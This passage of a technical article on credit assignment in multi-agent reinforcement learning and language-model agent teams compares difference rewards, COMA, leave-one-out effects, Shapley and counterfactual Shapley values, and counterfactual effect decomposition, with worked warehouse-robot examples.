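The subtracted term keeps the state and the other agents' actions fixed but replaces agent $i$'s action with the default. Agent $i$'s action can't change this term, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. The subtraction also removes rewards that $i$ can't influence. If a second team in the same warehouse earns 10 on half of all mornings, those earnings appear in both terms and cancel. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that the wonderful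 life utility usually has far better "learnability" than the team's reward, meaning roughly that an agent's own actions have a clearer effect on the utility.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the subtracted term in a difference reward as the reward the team would have received without the agent. That matches the formula only if the default action amounts to being absent. A difference reward and the leave-one-out effect of a whole robot also differ in whether the other robots may react.

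Take the morning when A opened the door, B carried the parcel and C waited. If we replace B's lift with "wait" and hold C's action fixed, the parcel stays where it is, so B's difference reward is 10. If we leave B out and run the team again, C picks up the parcel, so B's leave-one-out effect is 0. Both numbers are right, because B's lift was needed given what C actually did, but the team could have managed without B.

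*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) uses a version that sets the agent and everything it affected to a "zero state" and leaves the rest unchanged. If C waited because B was already lifting, removing B also removes C's behaviour. This avoids having to work out how C would have reacted, but it may compare the actual morning with one that could never have happened.

### COMA

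Foerster and colleagues raise two practical problems with difference rewards. One needs a simulator or an estimate of the reward function, with a separate calculation for every agent, and somebody has to pick the default action. Their training method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), avoids choosing a default. It trains a neural network called a critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their policies. It then scores agent $i$'s action by its advantage:

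$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|\tau_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

Here $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. The other agents' actions at this step again stay fixed, but an average over the agent's own policy replaces the default action. Wolpert and Tumer had already considered a comparison with the agent's average action, under the name aristocrat utility.

Suppose the door is open, C is waiting, and B has one chance to lift the parcel, which it takes with probability 0.8. The expected return is 10 if B lifts and 0 if it waits, so the average over B's policy is 8. Lifting has an advantage of 10 − 8 = 2, and waiting has an advantage of 0 − 8 = −8. The average advantage, weighted by the probability of each action, is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.

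They cancel in this way under any policy, which makes the advantage a poor measure of contribution. Once B has learned to lift every time, the average over its policy is 10 and the advantage of lifting is 0, even though there would still be no delivery without the lift. B's difference reward remains 10. The COMA advantage compares B's action with what B usually does in the same situation, which is useful for improving B's policy but not for dividing credit for a delivery.

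The COMA advantage averages over everything that chance decides after the current step, because $Q$ is an expectation. So despite its name, it is also not a counterfactual about one episode with its chance events held fixed. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each unit saw only its surroundings, and it did significantly better on average than other methods of the same family. This is good evidence that the comparison helps agents learn, but it has little bearing on whether the advantage explains a particular battle.

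### Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings in language-model teams

Lu and colleagues measured how much leave-one-out effects and Shapley values differ in working teams of language-model agents. They used four benchmarks: PlanCraft (the Minecraft-like planning tasks), WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling and email), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). Each team had four or five agents with different roles, all running on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments.

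The agents worked in one of four layouts. In the independent layout they worked separately, and in the decentralised one they shared findings. The centralised layout added an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and writes the final answer. The hybrid layout had both an orchestrator and direct links between the workers.

Lu and colleagues tried removing an agent, running it on another model, giving it an improved prompt, and asking a language model to judge what would happen without it. The teams were small enough for the researchers to evaluate every coalition and compute the full Shapley formula. They used 100 tasks per benchmark and ran each configuration three times.

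The table gives the Spearman correlation between the leave-one-out ranking and the Shapley ranking, averaged over the layouts. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Removal | Judged removal | Other model | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| WorkBench | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
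| LiveCodeBench | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

When also averaged over the benchmarks, the agreement ranges from 0.66 for changing the model to 0.82 for removal. Individual results are noisy because each ranking has only five agents, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single layout. Swapping two adjacent agents lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, and two random rankings will often have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance.

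Agreement for removal was lowest on WorkBench, at 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Two of the five WorkBench agents have the same role, handling customer records and email, so the low agreement partly has the same cause as in the light-box game. Adding the second of them to complete the full team gains nothing, though either can be useful in a smaller team. Most of the leave-one-out effects were also close to zero, so their ranking mostly reflects noise. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different underlying model, the decentralised figure was again 0.10.

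The two methods agreed most when the team couldn't work without one particular agent. On LiveCodeBench, only the Coder can write to the solution, so every coalition without it scores zero. Both methods unsurprisingly rank such an agent first, but an essential agent also makes their rankings of the other agents more similar. Another agent can add something only in the orders where it joins after the Coder, which is half of them. The orders in which it joins last therefore make up $2/n$ of those that count, instead of $1/n$ of all orders. (In the delivery example, A is the essential agent.) Lu and colleagues checked this by recomputing the Shapley values with the essential agent always present. The correlation between the two methods for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

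### When is the cheap measure good enough?

Leave-one-out effects require only $n+1$ coalitions instead of $2^n$. For six agents that is 7 instead of 64, or 63 if we skip the empty team. The saving in tokens ranged from 2.2 to 11.9 times and was smaller than the saving in coalitions in most of the experiments, presumably because leave-one-out teams are nearly complete and so use more tokens than small ones. Each run of the agent-removal experiment on BrowseComp-Plus cost about 1,860 dollars for leave-one-out and 4,160 dollars for Shapley values.

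Lu and colleagues then tested whether the Shapley ranking, which takes more computation, leads to better decisions. On 200 new tasks per benchmark, they intervened on the top-ranked agent, then on the top two, and so on until they had changed the whole team, and averaged the success rates along the way. The leave-one-out ranking did worse than the Shapley ranking by only 0.004 on average, when a typical success rate was 0.38. The largest gap in any setting was 0.040. This test can somewhat understate differences between rankings, because every ranking starts with the same unchanged team and ends with the same fully changed one. Still, the results suggest that the two rankings mostly disagreed about agents whose order didn't matter much.

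A smaller check by Feng and colleagues was less favourable. They define a model's "compositional strength" as its Shapley value in a group of collaborating models, but estimate it by the leave-one-out effect. To test the estimate, they ran all 16 coalitions of four specialised models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four datasets with four methods of collaboration, which gave 64 pairs of values. The leave-one-out effects had a correlation of 0.66 with the exact Shapley values and 0.61 with the Banzhaf values, but the rank correlations were only 0.42 and 0.31. The leave-one-out effects were also systematically lower, because the remaining models compensated for the missing one.

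A correlation of 0.66 means that the estimate accounts for less than half of the variance in the exact value, although Feng and colleagues say that it tracks that value closely. Some correlation also arises by construction, because with four players the leave-one-out effect has a weight of one quarter in the Shapley value. If a model's average contributions to coalitions of sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3 were uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlation would still be 0.5.

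This affects their main finding, that a model's score when working alone is a poor predictor of what it adds to a group. They found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 comparisons, but they measured contribution by leave-one-out, under which two excellent models with the same skills would both appear to contribute almost nothing. The choice of measure may therefore partly explain the result, though it is hard to say how much without the Shapley values for the larger groups.

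If the question is what happens when one agent leaves an otherwise unchanged team, the leave-one-out effect answers it exactly. It equals the Shapley value when each agent's contribution doesn't depend on who else is on the team. It is also a reasonable substitute for a Shapley ranking when some agents clearly matter much more than others and the agents' roles don't overlap. SHARP, a method for training language-model agents, also approximates Shapley credit with a leave-one-out difference. Overlapping roles are the main warning sign against this substitution, and one can often spot them in the agents' job descriptions before running anything.

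### Can a language model imagine the removal?

An even cheaper option is to show a language model what the team did and ask it to judge how the team would have done without a given agent. On PlanCraft, judging all coalitions this way cost about $7, compared with $264 for running them. Lu and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably with any of the four judges they tried.

On PlanCraft, the judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because they predicted success where the reduced team failed. In the layouts with an orchestrator, every judge's predictions for the coalitions were less accurate than guessing the average each time. In the centralised layout, the judges still put the coalitions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.80, so a judge could be useful for ranking there and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing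 an agent. In the hybrid layout, the predicted order mostly didn't match the actual order either.

More capable judges were not consistently better. On PlanCraft, GPT-5-mini came closer to the real results than GPT-5.4 did in every layout. Giving the judge a detailed rubric or having it revise its answer didn't help overall. Taking a majority vote of three answers improved the ranking in three of the four layouts but not the predicted success rates. Some disagreement is unavoidable because even repeated real removals gave rankings that correlated at only 0.76 to 0.86 with each other, but this variation doesn't explain why the judges' errors mostly go in one direction.

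The judges did well on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked independently, because the judges only had to notice that a team without its Coder can't write code. When the agents could communicate, the judges gave many teams without a Coder a fair chance of success, although none of those teams solved a task.

### The kind of replacement changes the question

In these experiments, the change made to the agent mattered more than the method of averaging over coalitions. Removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 0.16 to 0.34 when averaged with Shapley's weights, while running it on another model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed the rate by between −0.04 and +0.03. Removing the LiveCodeBench Coder lowered the rate by more than 0.6 in the layouts without an orchestrator, but improving its prompt raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. An agent can be indispensable even if a better prompt would hardly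 improve its work.

This matters when such scores are used to choose what to fix. CG-OPO computes Shapley values by removing agents, then improves the prompts of the agents it identifies as bottlenecks. Lu and colleagues compared it with rankings based on the effect of the improved prompts themselves. When one prompt was improved, the average success rate was 44.2% with CG-OPO's choice, 48.0% when choosing by the leave-one-out effect of the new prompts, and 49.1% when choosing by their Shapley values, which average that effect over all coalitions. Most of the gain therefore came from measuring the effect of new prompts instead of the effect of removing agents. The leave-one-out version also used 12% fewer tokens than CG-OPO and 79% fewer than the Shapley version.

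The effect of running an agent on another model depends on which model is used. In a separate test on PlanCraft with five substitute models, the leave-one-out rankings varied with the substitute, particularly among the less important agents. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so giving an agent this model was much the same as removing it.

The choice of which result to measure can matter as much as the choice of replacement. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that imitates a medical consultation, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. They scored the team on diagnostic accuracy and on questions of medical ethics, and the two scores ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. Replacing the model behind the Specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. The accuracy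 differences are small, and with only 100 diagnostic questions, 0.01 is a single question, so their exact order means little. In a more useful follow-up test, replacing the models behind three agents that seemed to hurt the ethics score raised it by 4 percentage points without lowering accuracy, while removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

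## Can credit be divided among the actions of one episode?

When the three actions of one morning were the players and "wait" replaced any action left out, A, B and C got credits of 5, 5 and 0. That calculation assumed that "wait" was the right replacement and that C would have gone on waiting if B had not lifted the parcel. Lee and colleagues address both assumptions for observed events in general, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the result to the actions of a single episode.

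### From a why-question to a Shapley value

Why-questions are often ambiguous because they don't say what the outcome is being compared with. If an economy grew by 2%, someone who expected 5% will want a different explanation from someone who expected a recession. Lee and colleagues therefore define a why-query, which specifies the outcome to explain, the variables the explanation may use, and the evidence about what happened. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they take an explanation to be information about an event's causal history.

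Their basic measure is the natural total effect of a set of variables $Z$. Take the event as it happened, with its noise $u$. Replace the variables in $Z$ with the values they would have in a fresh, unrelated draw of the noise, $u'$. Let everything else follow its usual equations under the old noise, and see how much the outcome $Y$ changes:

$$\mathrm{NTE}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\bigl[\,Y(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u)\,\bigr]$$

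The average over $u$ includes only noise values that fit the observed event, while $u'$ can be any noise value that normally occurs. The replacement is therefore a value the variable normally takes, so nobody has to choose a default such as "wait".

Suppose C is away for repairs, A opens the door on 90% of mornings, and B lifts the parcel on 50% of mornings, independently of A. This morning A opened the door, B lifted the parcel, and the team earned 10.

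| Replaced | Chance of delivery | Natural total effect |
|---|---|---|
| A's action | 0.9 | 1 |
| B's action | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both | 0.45 | 5.5 |

The effect of replacing a set of actions matters because replacing them one at a time can miss causes. If it rained while the sprinkler was on, the grass would have been wet without the rain and also without the sprinkler. Only replacing both shows that they contributed to the wet grass.

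The generalized direct effect is what one more variable adds to the effect of a set:

$$\mathrm{GDE}_Z(X) = \mathrm{NTE}(Z \cup \{X\}) - \mathrm{NTE}(Z)$$

B's action adds 5 if we replace it first and 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 if we replace it after A's. A's action adds 1 if replaced first and 0.5 if replaced second. The counterfactual Shapley value averages these amounts over all orders, which gives 4.75 for B and 0.75 for A. These values sum to 5.5, the amount by which this morning's result exceeded the team's average of 4.5.

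Here the players join a set of replaced actions, whereas earlier they joined a coalition of kept actions. The Shapley values are the same either way, because each order of replacing actions is the reverse of an order of joining the coalition. If we always replaced an action with "wait", each effect in the table would be 10, and A and B would get 5 each, as before.

### Three requirements

Lee and colleagues ask three things of an explanation that assigns a number to each variable.

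Causal admissibility requires that a variable receive zero credit if changing it could not have changed the outcome, for any setting of the other variables and any noise consistent with the evidence. Counterfactual Shapley values satisfy this requirement because every term in the average is zero for such a variable.

Causal explanatory power requires the reverse, that causes get nonzero credit. This holds except when positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose that raising $X_1$ by one unit lowers the outcome by 1 directly but also raises $X_2$ by one unit, which adds 2. The effect of $X_1$ is then +1 when $X_2$ can respond and −1 when it can't, so its Shapley value is 0. The same happens with the forklift that breaks goods when alone but delivers them with a spotter. Lee and colleagues prove that cancellation happens in almost no models, because it takes an exact numerical coincidence,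 and they propose reporting the variance of the contributions next to the average to reveal it. But rewards in simple team tasks tend to be round numbers, which makes cancellation more likely than the theorem suggests. Li and colleagues claim without exception that actions which affect the outcome get nonzero credit, but they overlook cancellation in their proof.

Causal normality requires that, other things being equal, a more unusual cause gets more credit. This requirement comes from psychological work by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller on how people explain events. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen, but people name the lightning as the cause. If lightning strikes with a probability of 1% and oxygen is present with a probability of 99%, the definition gives lightning a credit of 0.985 and oxygen a credit of 0.005.

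That is sensible for a newspaper report about a fire, but it is awkward for the robots. A's share is as low as 0.75 only because A is reliable, yet there would have been no delivery if A had left the door shut. The share measures how much A's action departed from what was expected, so a manager who reads it as a measure of need will replace the wrong robot.

### Association and intervention give different answers

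The same averaging gives different results when the game uses a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy. The observational version sets $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S]$, the average outcome among cases in which the variables in $S$ had their observed values. In an example from Lee and colleagues, shark attacks and ice cream sales are high in the same half of all months, and profit depends only on sales. In a month when all three are high, the observational Shapley values are 0.25 for ice cream sales and 0.25 for shark attacks.

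The interventional version avoids this by setting the variables instead of selecting cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_S)]$$

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call the result the do-Shapley value in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (2022). They prove that it is the only measure that satisfies four axioms for causal contributions. One axiom requires that causally irrelevant variables, such as the sharks, receive zero credit.

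But a do-Shapley value averages over everyone, even when we know more about the case at hand. Suppose that half of all students have good study habits, and the same half sleep well before an exam. A quarter of students always do well, a quarter always do badly, and the rest do well if they have good habits or have slept well. Alice slept well and did well. She must therefore have good habits, so her sleep made no difference to her result. Yet making everyone sleep well would raise the share who do well from 50% to 75%, because it would help some students with bad habits. The do-Shapley value of Alice's sleep is therefore 0.125, while its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.

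Lee and colleagues also compared the three versions on pictures of coloured digits. Zeros were white, and each other digit tended to have its own hue. They trained one image classifier on the coloured pictures and another on grey copies. When they shifted the hues, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, while the second stayed at 99.4%, so only the first relied on colour. The observational values were nonetheless the same for both classifiers. The interventional values correctly gave hue no credit in the second classifier, but in the first they gave it credit even for white zeros, which have no hue to change. The counterfactual values were right for both classifiers. This is a fair test of whether the three versions behave as defined. It was possible because the researchers had written the model that produced the pictures, so they knew how each picture would have looked in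 another colour.

Do-Shapley values have become easier to compute, which is a practical argument for using them. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use the fact that many coalitions must have the same value. If $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_2$, then also setting $X_1$ makes no difference once $X_2$ is set. They group these equivalent coalitions and evaluate each group once. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, which ranges from roughly $d$ to $2^d$ for $d$ variables. In a chain of twenty variables, each affecting only the next, there are about twenty groups instead of a million coalitions. They also prove that checking each variable on its own is enough to tell whether data and a causal diagram determine all the required effects.

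The method is unlikely to save much computation for the actions of an episode. An early action usually changes the later states directly, and setting the later actions does not block that effect, so few coalitions are equivalent. An exact do-Shapley value, such as the 0.125 for Alice's sleep, still describes the effects of interventions.

### Replaying an episode with some actions replaced

Li and colleagues treat each of the $T$ actions in one recorded $T$-step episode as a player. Their simulation starts in the recorded first state, with a list of the actions to replace, and proceeds step by step.

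1. If the current action is on the list, draw a new one from a baseline policy.
2. If it isn't on the list and the current state is the same as in the recording, keep the recorded action.
3. If it isn't on the list but the state has changed, draw an action from the agent's own policy.
4. If both the state and the action now match the recording, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise draw new ones from the environment.

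A replacement can match the recorded action, in which case nothing changes. A run that has diverged can also return by chance to the recorded state for that step, and it then goes back to copying the recording.

At the end, one subtracts the simulated return $Y^Z$ from the recorded return $Y$ to get $f(Z) = Y - Y^Z$, where $Z$ is the set of replaced actions. The credit of the action at step $t$ is a weighted sum of these differences over all sets:

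$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \ni t} \frac{f(Z)}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|-1}} \;-\; \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{f(Z)}{T\binom{T-1}{|Z|}}$$

This is Shapley's formula with the terms regrouped so that each simulated run counts towards the credit of every action, positively for the actions it replaced and negatively for those it kept. Actions therefore don't need separate runs. Since $2^T$ sets are usually too many to simulate, Li and colleagues sample them, favouring very small and very large sets because those have the largest weights.

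The order of replacement has nothing to do with the order of the steps in time, which always stays the same. (*SSVPO*, a training method for language models that reason in steps, is different in that it reorders the steps themselves.)

The baseline policy can be a random policy, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy. Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy in training, where the credits serve as a learning signal that works particularly well in noisy tasks. For explaining an episode, this baseline has the same drawback as COMA's advantage, because a robot that always does the same thing in the same state gets zero credit for every action.

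### The door and the key

Their clearest illustration of the baseline is DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in the next room. They took a 13-step episode, the shortest possible, and estimated the credits from 4,096 sampled sets of actions, repeating the estimate with 20 random seeds.

With random actions as the baseline, the credit was spread almost evenly over the 13 steps. If every step is necessary, replacing any set of steps has the same result as replacing one, so the steps split the credit equally, like the two robots with the heavy crate. Steps after the agent unlocked the door received less credit, because even a random agent sometimes reaches a nearby goal by chance.

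The other baseline was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. After the door is open, the navigator takes the same steps as the agent, so the credit for those steps fell to about zero. The steps it can't reproduce (picking up the key, unlocking the door and some of the moves in the first room) shared all the credit equally.

Under both baselines, picking up the key got about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later, although neither brings any reward by itself. This is an advantage over methods that give most credit to whatever came just before the reward. But which steps mattered depends on the baseline. Credit measured against the random baseline shows which steps the agent had to get right, while credit measured against the navigator shows what the agent did beyond finding its way.

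The equal split also depends on what happens after a mistake. Under the third rule of the simulation, if one replacement throws an agent off course, the agent continues with its own policy. A capable agent with time to spare would turn round and still reach the goal, so each step would get much less credit. Li and colleagues write that every step has to be correct for success, so the episode presumably leaves no time for such corrections.

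### Skill and luck

DoorKey involves no luck once the episode has started. Li and colleagues study luck with a task in which the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly at the last step and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the last action is. The actions in between have no effect on either branch.

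They argue that a good method should give the first action more credit in a successful skill episode than in a luck episode, and should give the last action on the luck branch no credit. They report that only their method did both. The advantage, which compares an action's expected return with the average over the policy, correctly gives the last action on the luck branch no credit, because both choices there have an expected return of 0.5. But if the agent acts at random, the skill and luck branches also both have an expected return of 0.5, so the advantage gives the first action no credit in either episode.

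We can calculate the credits by hand from the rules of the simulation, with random actions as the baseline and no discounting. In a skill episode that earned 1, replacing the last action changes it half the time, which lowers the expected return by 0.5. If we have already replaced the first action, the run stays on the skill branch only half the time, so replacing the last action lowers the expected return by 0.25. The last action's credit is the average of these two reductions, 0.375. Replacing the first action while the last one is still in place lowers the expected return by 0.25, because half the time the agent ends up on a branch with an expected return of 0.5. If we have already replaced the last action, replacing the first has no effect, since both branches then have an expected return of 0.5. The first action's credit is therefore 0.125, the average of 0.25 and 0.

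In a luck episode that earned 1, the same rules give the last action a credit of 0.1875 rather than zero. Half the time the replacement differs from the recorded action, and the fourth rule then draws a new reward, which averages 0.5 instead of the recorded 1. Replacing the last action therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.25, or by 0.125 if we have already replaced the first action, and the credit is the average of these two amounts. In a luck episode that earned 0, the credit is −0.1875. An action that doesn't affect the odds therefore gets credit for good luck and blame for bad luck, and its credit is zero only when averaged over many episodes.

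### One coin or two?

The reason is an assumption that Li and colleagues call counterfactual independence. It treats the noise in each combination of state and action as separate from the noise in every other. On the luck branch, each of the two possible last actions has its own coin, so we can't tell from one coin landing well how the other would have landed.

As with the coin behind C's decision to wait, two other models fit the data equally well. In one, a single coin flip determines the reward regardless of the agent's action, so the last action makes no difference in any episode. In the other, the agent is rewarded for one action if the coin lands heads and for the other action if it lands tails.

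| Episode | Model | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, reward 1 | Any | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck, reward 1 | Separate coins | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Luck, reward 1 | One coin, same result for both actions | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck, reward 1 | One coin, opposite results | 0.125 | 0.375 |

For a luck episode with reward 0, all the credits have the opposite sign.

In the last model, the credits for a lucky win are identical to those for a skilful one. The agent wins the lucky episode in that model because of its last action, in the sense that the other action would have lost, even though it couldn't have known which to choose. The first action doesn't get more credit for the skilful win than for the lucky one in any of the models, so the finding that it gets more on the skill branch can't hold for every pair of single episodes. It does hold if we average the credit in the luck episodes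 over wins and losses, which gives zero.

The paper's appendices treat the coin both ways without discussing the difference. The proof that irrelevant actions get zero credit assumes that changing the action leaves the outcome the same under any given noise, which is true with one shared coin. The simulation algorithm draws a new reward whenever the action changes, which corresponds to separate coins. Another example has a single step and a return of $100U + X$, where $U$ is a fair coin worth 0 or 1 and $X$ is the action, also 0 or 1. Li and colleagues use the same $U$ for both actions and find that choosing 1 instead of 0 always has an effect of exactly 1. Redrawing the coin, as their algorithm does, would give an estimated effect of 51 when $U$ was 1 in the episode and −49 when it was 0. The average is still 1, but neither estimate is useful for explaining the episode.

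The same thing happens in the longer training version of the task, in which random noise affects the reward at every one of 100 steps. Under the simulation's rules, a typical irrelevant action gets three eighths of the noise at its step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, as in one of the settings, that credit is typically around 1.1 in size, while the two actions that matter in a successful skill episode share 0.5. This may be tolerable for training, because a learner sees many episodes and the errors average out, but it is a serious flaw when explaining a single episode.

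Li and colleagues correctly point out that the assumption doesn't restrict the task, since one can write any Markov decision process with independent noise. The assumption is therefore harmless for anything that depends only on probabilities, such as which policy is best. But for the same reason, nothing about the task supports the assumption, so the answer it gives to the counterfactual question is a convention.

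Lee and colleagues had already described a pair of models like the ordinary and the rigged bet on a coin. The do-Shapley value of a winning choice is zero in both models, but its counterfactual Shapley value is positive in the model like the ordinary bet and zero in the one like the rigged bet. They also prove that, for binary variables, no amount of observational data alone can determine these values. They recommend reporting the range of values that fit the data and the causal diagram, and describe a way to compute it.

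For the last action in a lucky win, the credit ranges from 0 to 0.375. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 0.1875, but the range is too wide to tell luck from skill. Narrowing it requires some knowledge of how the chance event happens. If the coin lands before the agent acts and the action can't affect it, the same coin result applies whichever action the agent takes, and the credit is 0. In a simulator, an engineer can check this in the code or with a replay.

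### When the actions belong to several agents

All of these experiments have only one agent. With several agents, every action of every agent can be a player, as in the simulated economies of Tang and colleagues, but just three robots acting over 13 steps give about 550 billion possible sets of replaced actions. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) also divide rewards over agents and time steps in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

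A more important change is that the other agents can react. On the morning when A opened the door, B carried the parcel and C waited, C moved last, and its policy was to step forward half the time. Suppose we replace B's action with the baseline, "wait". The parcel is then still on the floor when C's turn comes. Because the state has changed, the simulation draws a new action for C instead of keeping the recorded one, and C delivers the parcel half the time. Replacing B's action alone therefore lowers the expected reward by 5 instead of 10, and part of the effect passes through C.

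The result depends on C's random numbers in the same way as the lucky win depended on the coin.

| What C would have done if B had waited | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited again (same coin) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Either, with equal probability (separate coins) | 5.83 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| Carried the parcel (opposite results) | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The first row repeats the values we got when we treated C's waiting as fixed. In the last row, C is a perfect substitute for B, and the credits for the three actions equal the Shapley values of whole robots in the original delivery example. Li and colleagues' simulation would give the middle row.

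C gets credit in the lower two rows even though it waited and the replacement for its action was also to wait. This happens because a kept action can change in the simulation if the state changes, while a replaced action is always "wait". C's 0.83 is therefore credit for having been ready to step in, a part of its policy that it never used that morning. Giving credit only for what the robots actually did requires holding all the kept actions fixed, as in the first row, even if the robots would never have produced some of the resulting runs.

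With several agents, the result also depends on what counts as a changed state. A robot at the far end of the warehouse may not observe whether B lifted the parcel. If the simulation compares the whole state of the warehouse with the recording, it will draw a new action for that robot as soon as anything differs, and B's lift will seem to affect a robot that could not have observed it. It is better to compare only what each agent has observed, and to keep its recorded action as long as those observations are unchanged.

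## How is the effect of one action divided among agents?

When we replaced B's lift with "wait" in the delivery example, part of the effect passed through C, which might have carried the parcel instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues study such effects in their ICML 2025 paper on counterfactual effect decomposition. They choose one action from one episode, ask what a different action would have changed, and divide that change between the agents' later reactions and the environment.

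The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment, which a clinician accepts or overrides. In one episode where the treatment failed, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

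This 0.82 is the total counterfactual effect of the alternative action $a$:

$$\mathrm{TCFE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded episode, $\tau(Y)$ is its outcome (0 for failure), and $Y_a$ is the outcome if the action had been $a$. The average covers only noise values that could have produced the recorded episode. The formula computes a plain counterfactual, such as whether the parcel would have arrived if B had waited, and doesn't use coalitions or Shapley values. The Shapley value is used later to divide part of the 0.82 among the agents, which won't correct any error the model made in estimating the 0.82.

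### Reactions and direct effects

The vasopressors could have helped by changing the patient's condition and by changing what the AI and the clinician did afterwards. To separate these two effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues combine parts of the recorded episode with parts of its alternative version.

The total agent-specific effect keeps the recorded action (ventilation at step 10) but makes both agents act afterwards as they would have acted after vasopressors. If $Y_I$ is the outcome of that mixed run, then

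$$\text{tot-ASE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)$$

The state-specific effect does the opposite. It gives the patient vasopressors at step 10 but holds all later actions at their recorded values.

In general, these two effects don't add up to the total. Suppose A leaves the door shut, so B and C wait and the parcel stays where it is. If A had opened the door, B would have carried the parcel through.

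| A's action | Actions of B and C | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves door shut | As recorded | 0 |
| Leaves door shut | As if A had opened it | 0 |
| Opens door | As recorded | 0 |
| Opens door | As if A had opened it | 10 |

The total counterfactual effect of opening the door is 10. But the agent-specific effect is 0, because B can't carry a parcel through a shut door, and the state-specific effect is 0, because an open door is no use if nobody moves. These two effects each measure one change by itself, and here neither change achieves anything without the other.

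The parts do add up if we measure the second change after making the first. The reverse state-specific effect starts from the alternative episode, with the new action and the new reactions, and switches only the action back:

$$\text{r-SSE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau]$$

The theorem that joins the three quantities is then

$$\mathrm{TCFE} = \text{tot-ASE} - \text{r-SSE}$$

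The equation holds because $\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau]$ appears in both terms on the right and cancels. In the shut-door example, the reverse effect is 0 − 10 = −10, so the total effect is 0 − (−10) = 10. For the sepsis patient, the agent-specific effect is about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the action's influence on the patient's state.

However, the theorem's split depends on changing the reactions first and the action second. The opposite order would also give two parts that add up to the total, but they could be very different. With the shut door, the theorem assigns the whole 10 to the environment, while the opposite order assigns it all to the agents' reactions. Averaging over both orders would give 5 and 5, which are the Shapley values if the players are "the action" and "the reactions". Triantafyllou and colleagues average over orders when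 they divide an effect among agents, but not at this first step, so the 45.6% and 54.4% depend partly on which change they chose to make first.

### Letting only some agents react

To divide the agent-specific effect, Triantafyllou and colleagues let a coalition $S$ of agents react while all other agents remain present but repeat their recorded actions. The action being studied also stays as recorded. The coalition's value, $v(S)$, is the resulting change in the outcome, and Shapley's formula turns these values into a share for each agent. By contrast, when Lu and colleagues replace some agents in a language-model team, the others can respond to the replacement.

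Suppose A opens the door but doesn't beep, so B and C wait because they don't know it is open. A beep would have made both of them try to lift the load. The beep itself wouldn't have moved anything, so its whole effect of 10 would have passed through B and C.

| Load | Only B reacts | Only C reacts | Both react | Shapley values of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy crate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
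| Light box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 |

The separate effects add up to 0 for the crate and 20 for the box, while the Shapley values add up to 10 for each.

For the sepsis patient, the AI's later reactions get about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own get about 19%. The clinician gets a share even though the changed action was also the clinician's, because every later action counts as a reaction, whoever takes it.

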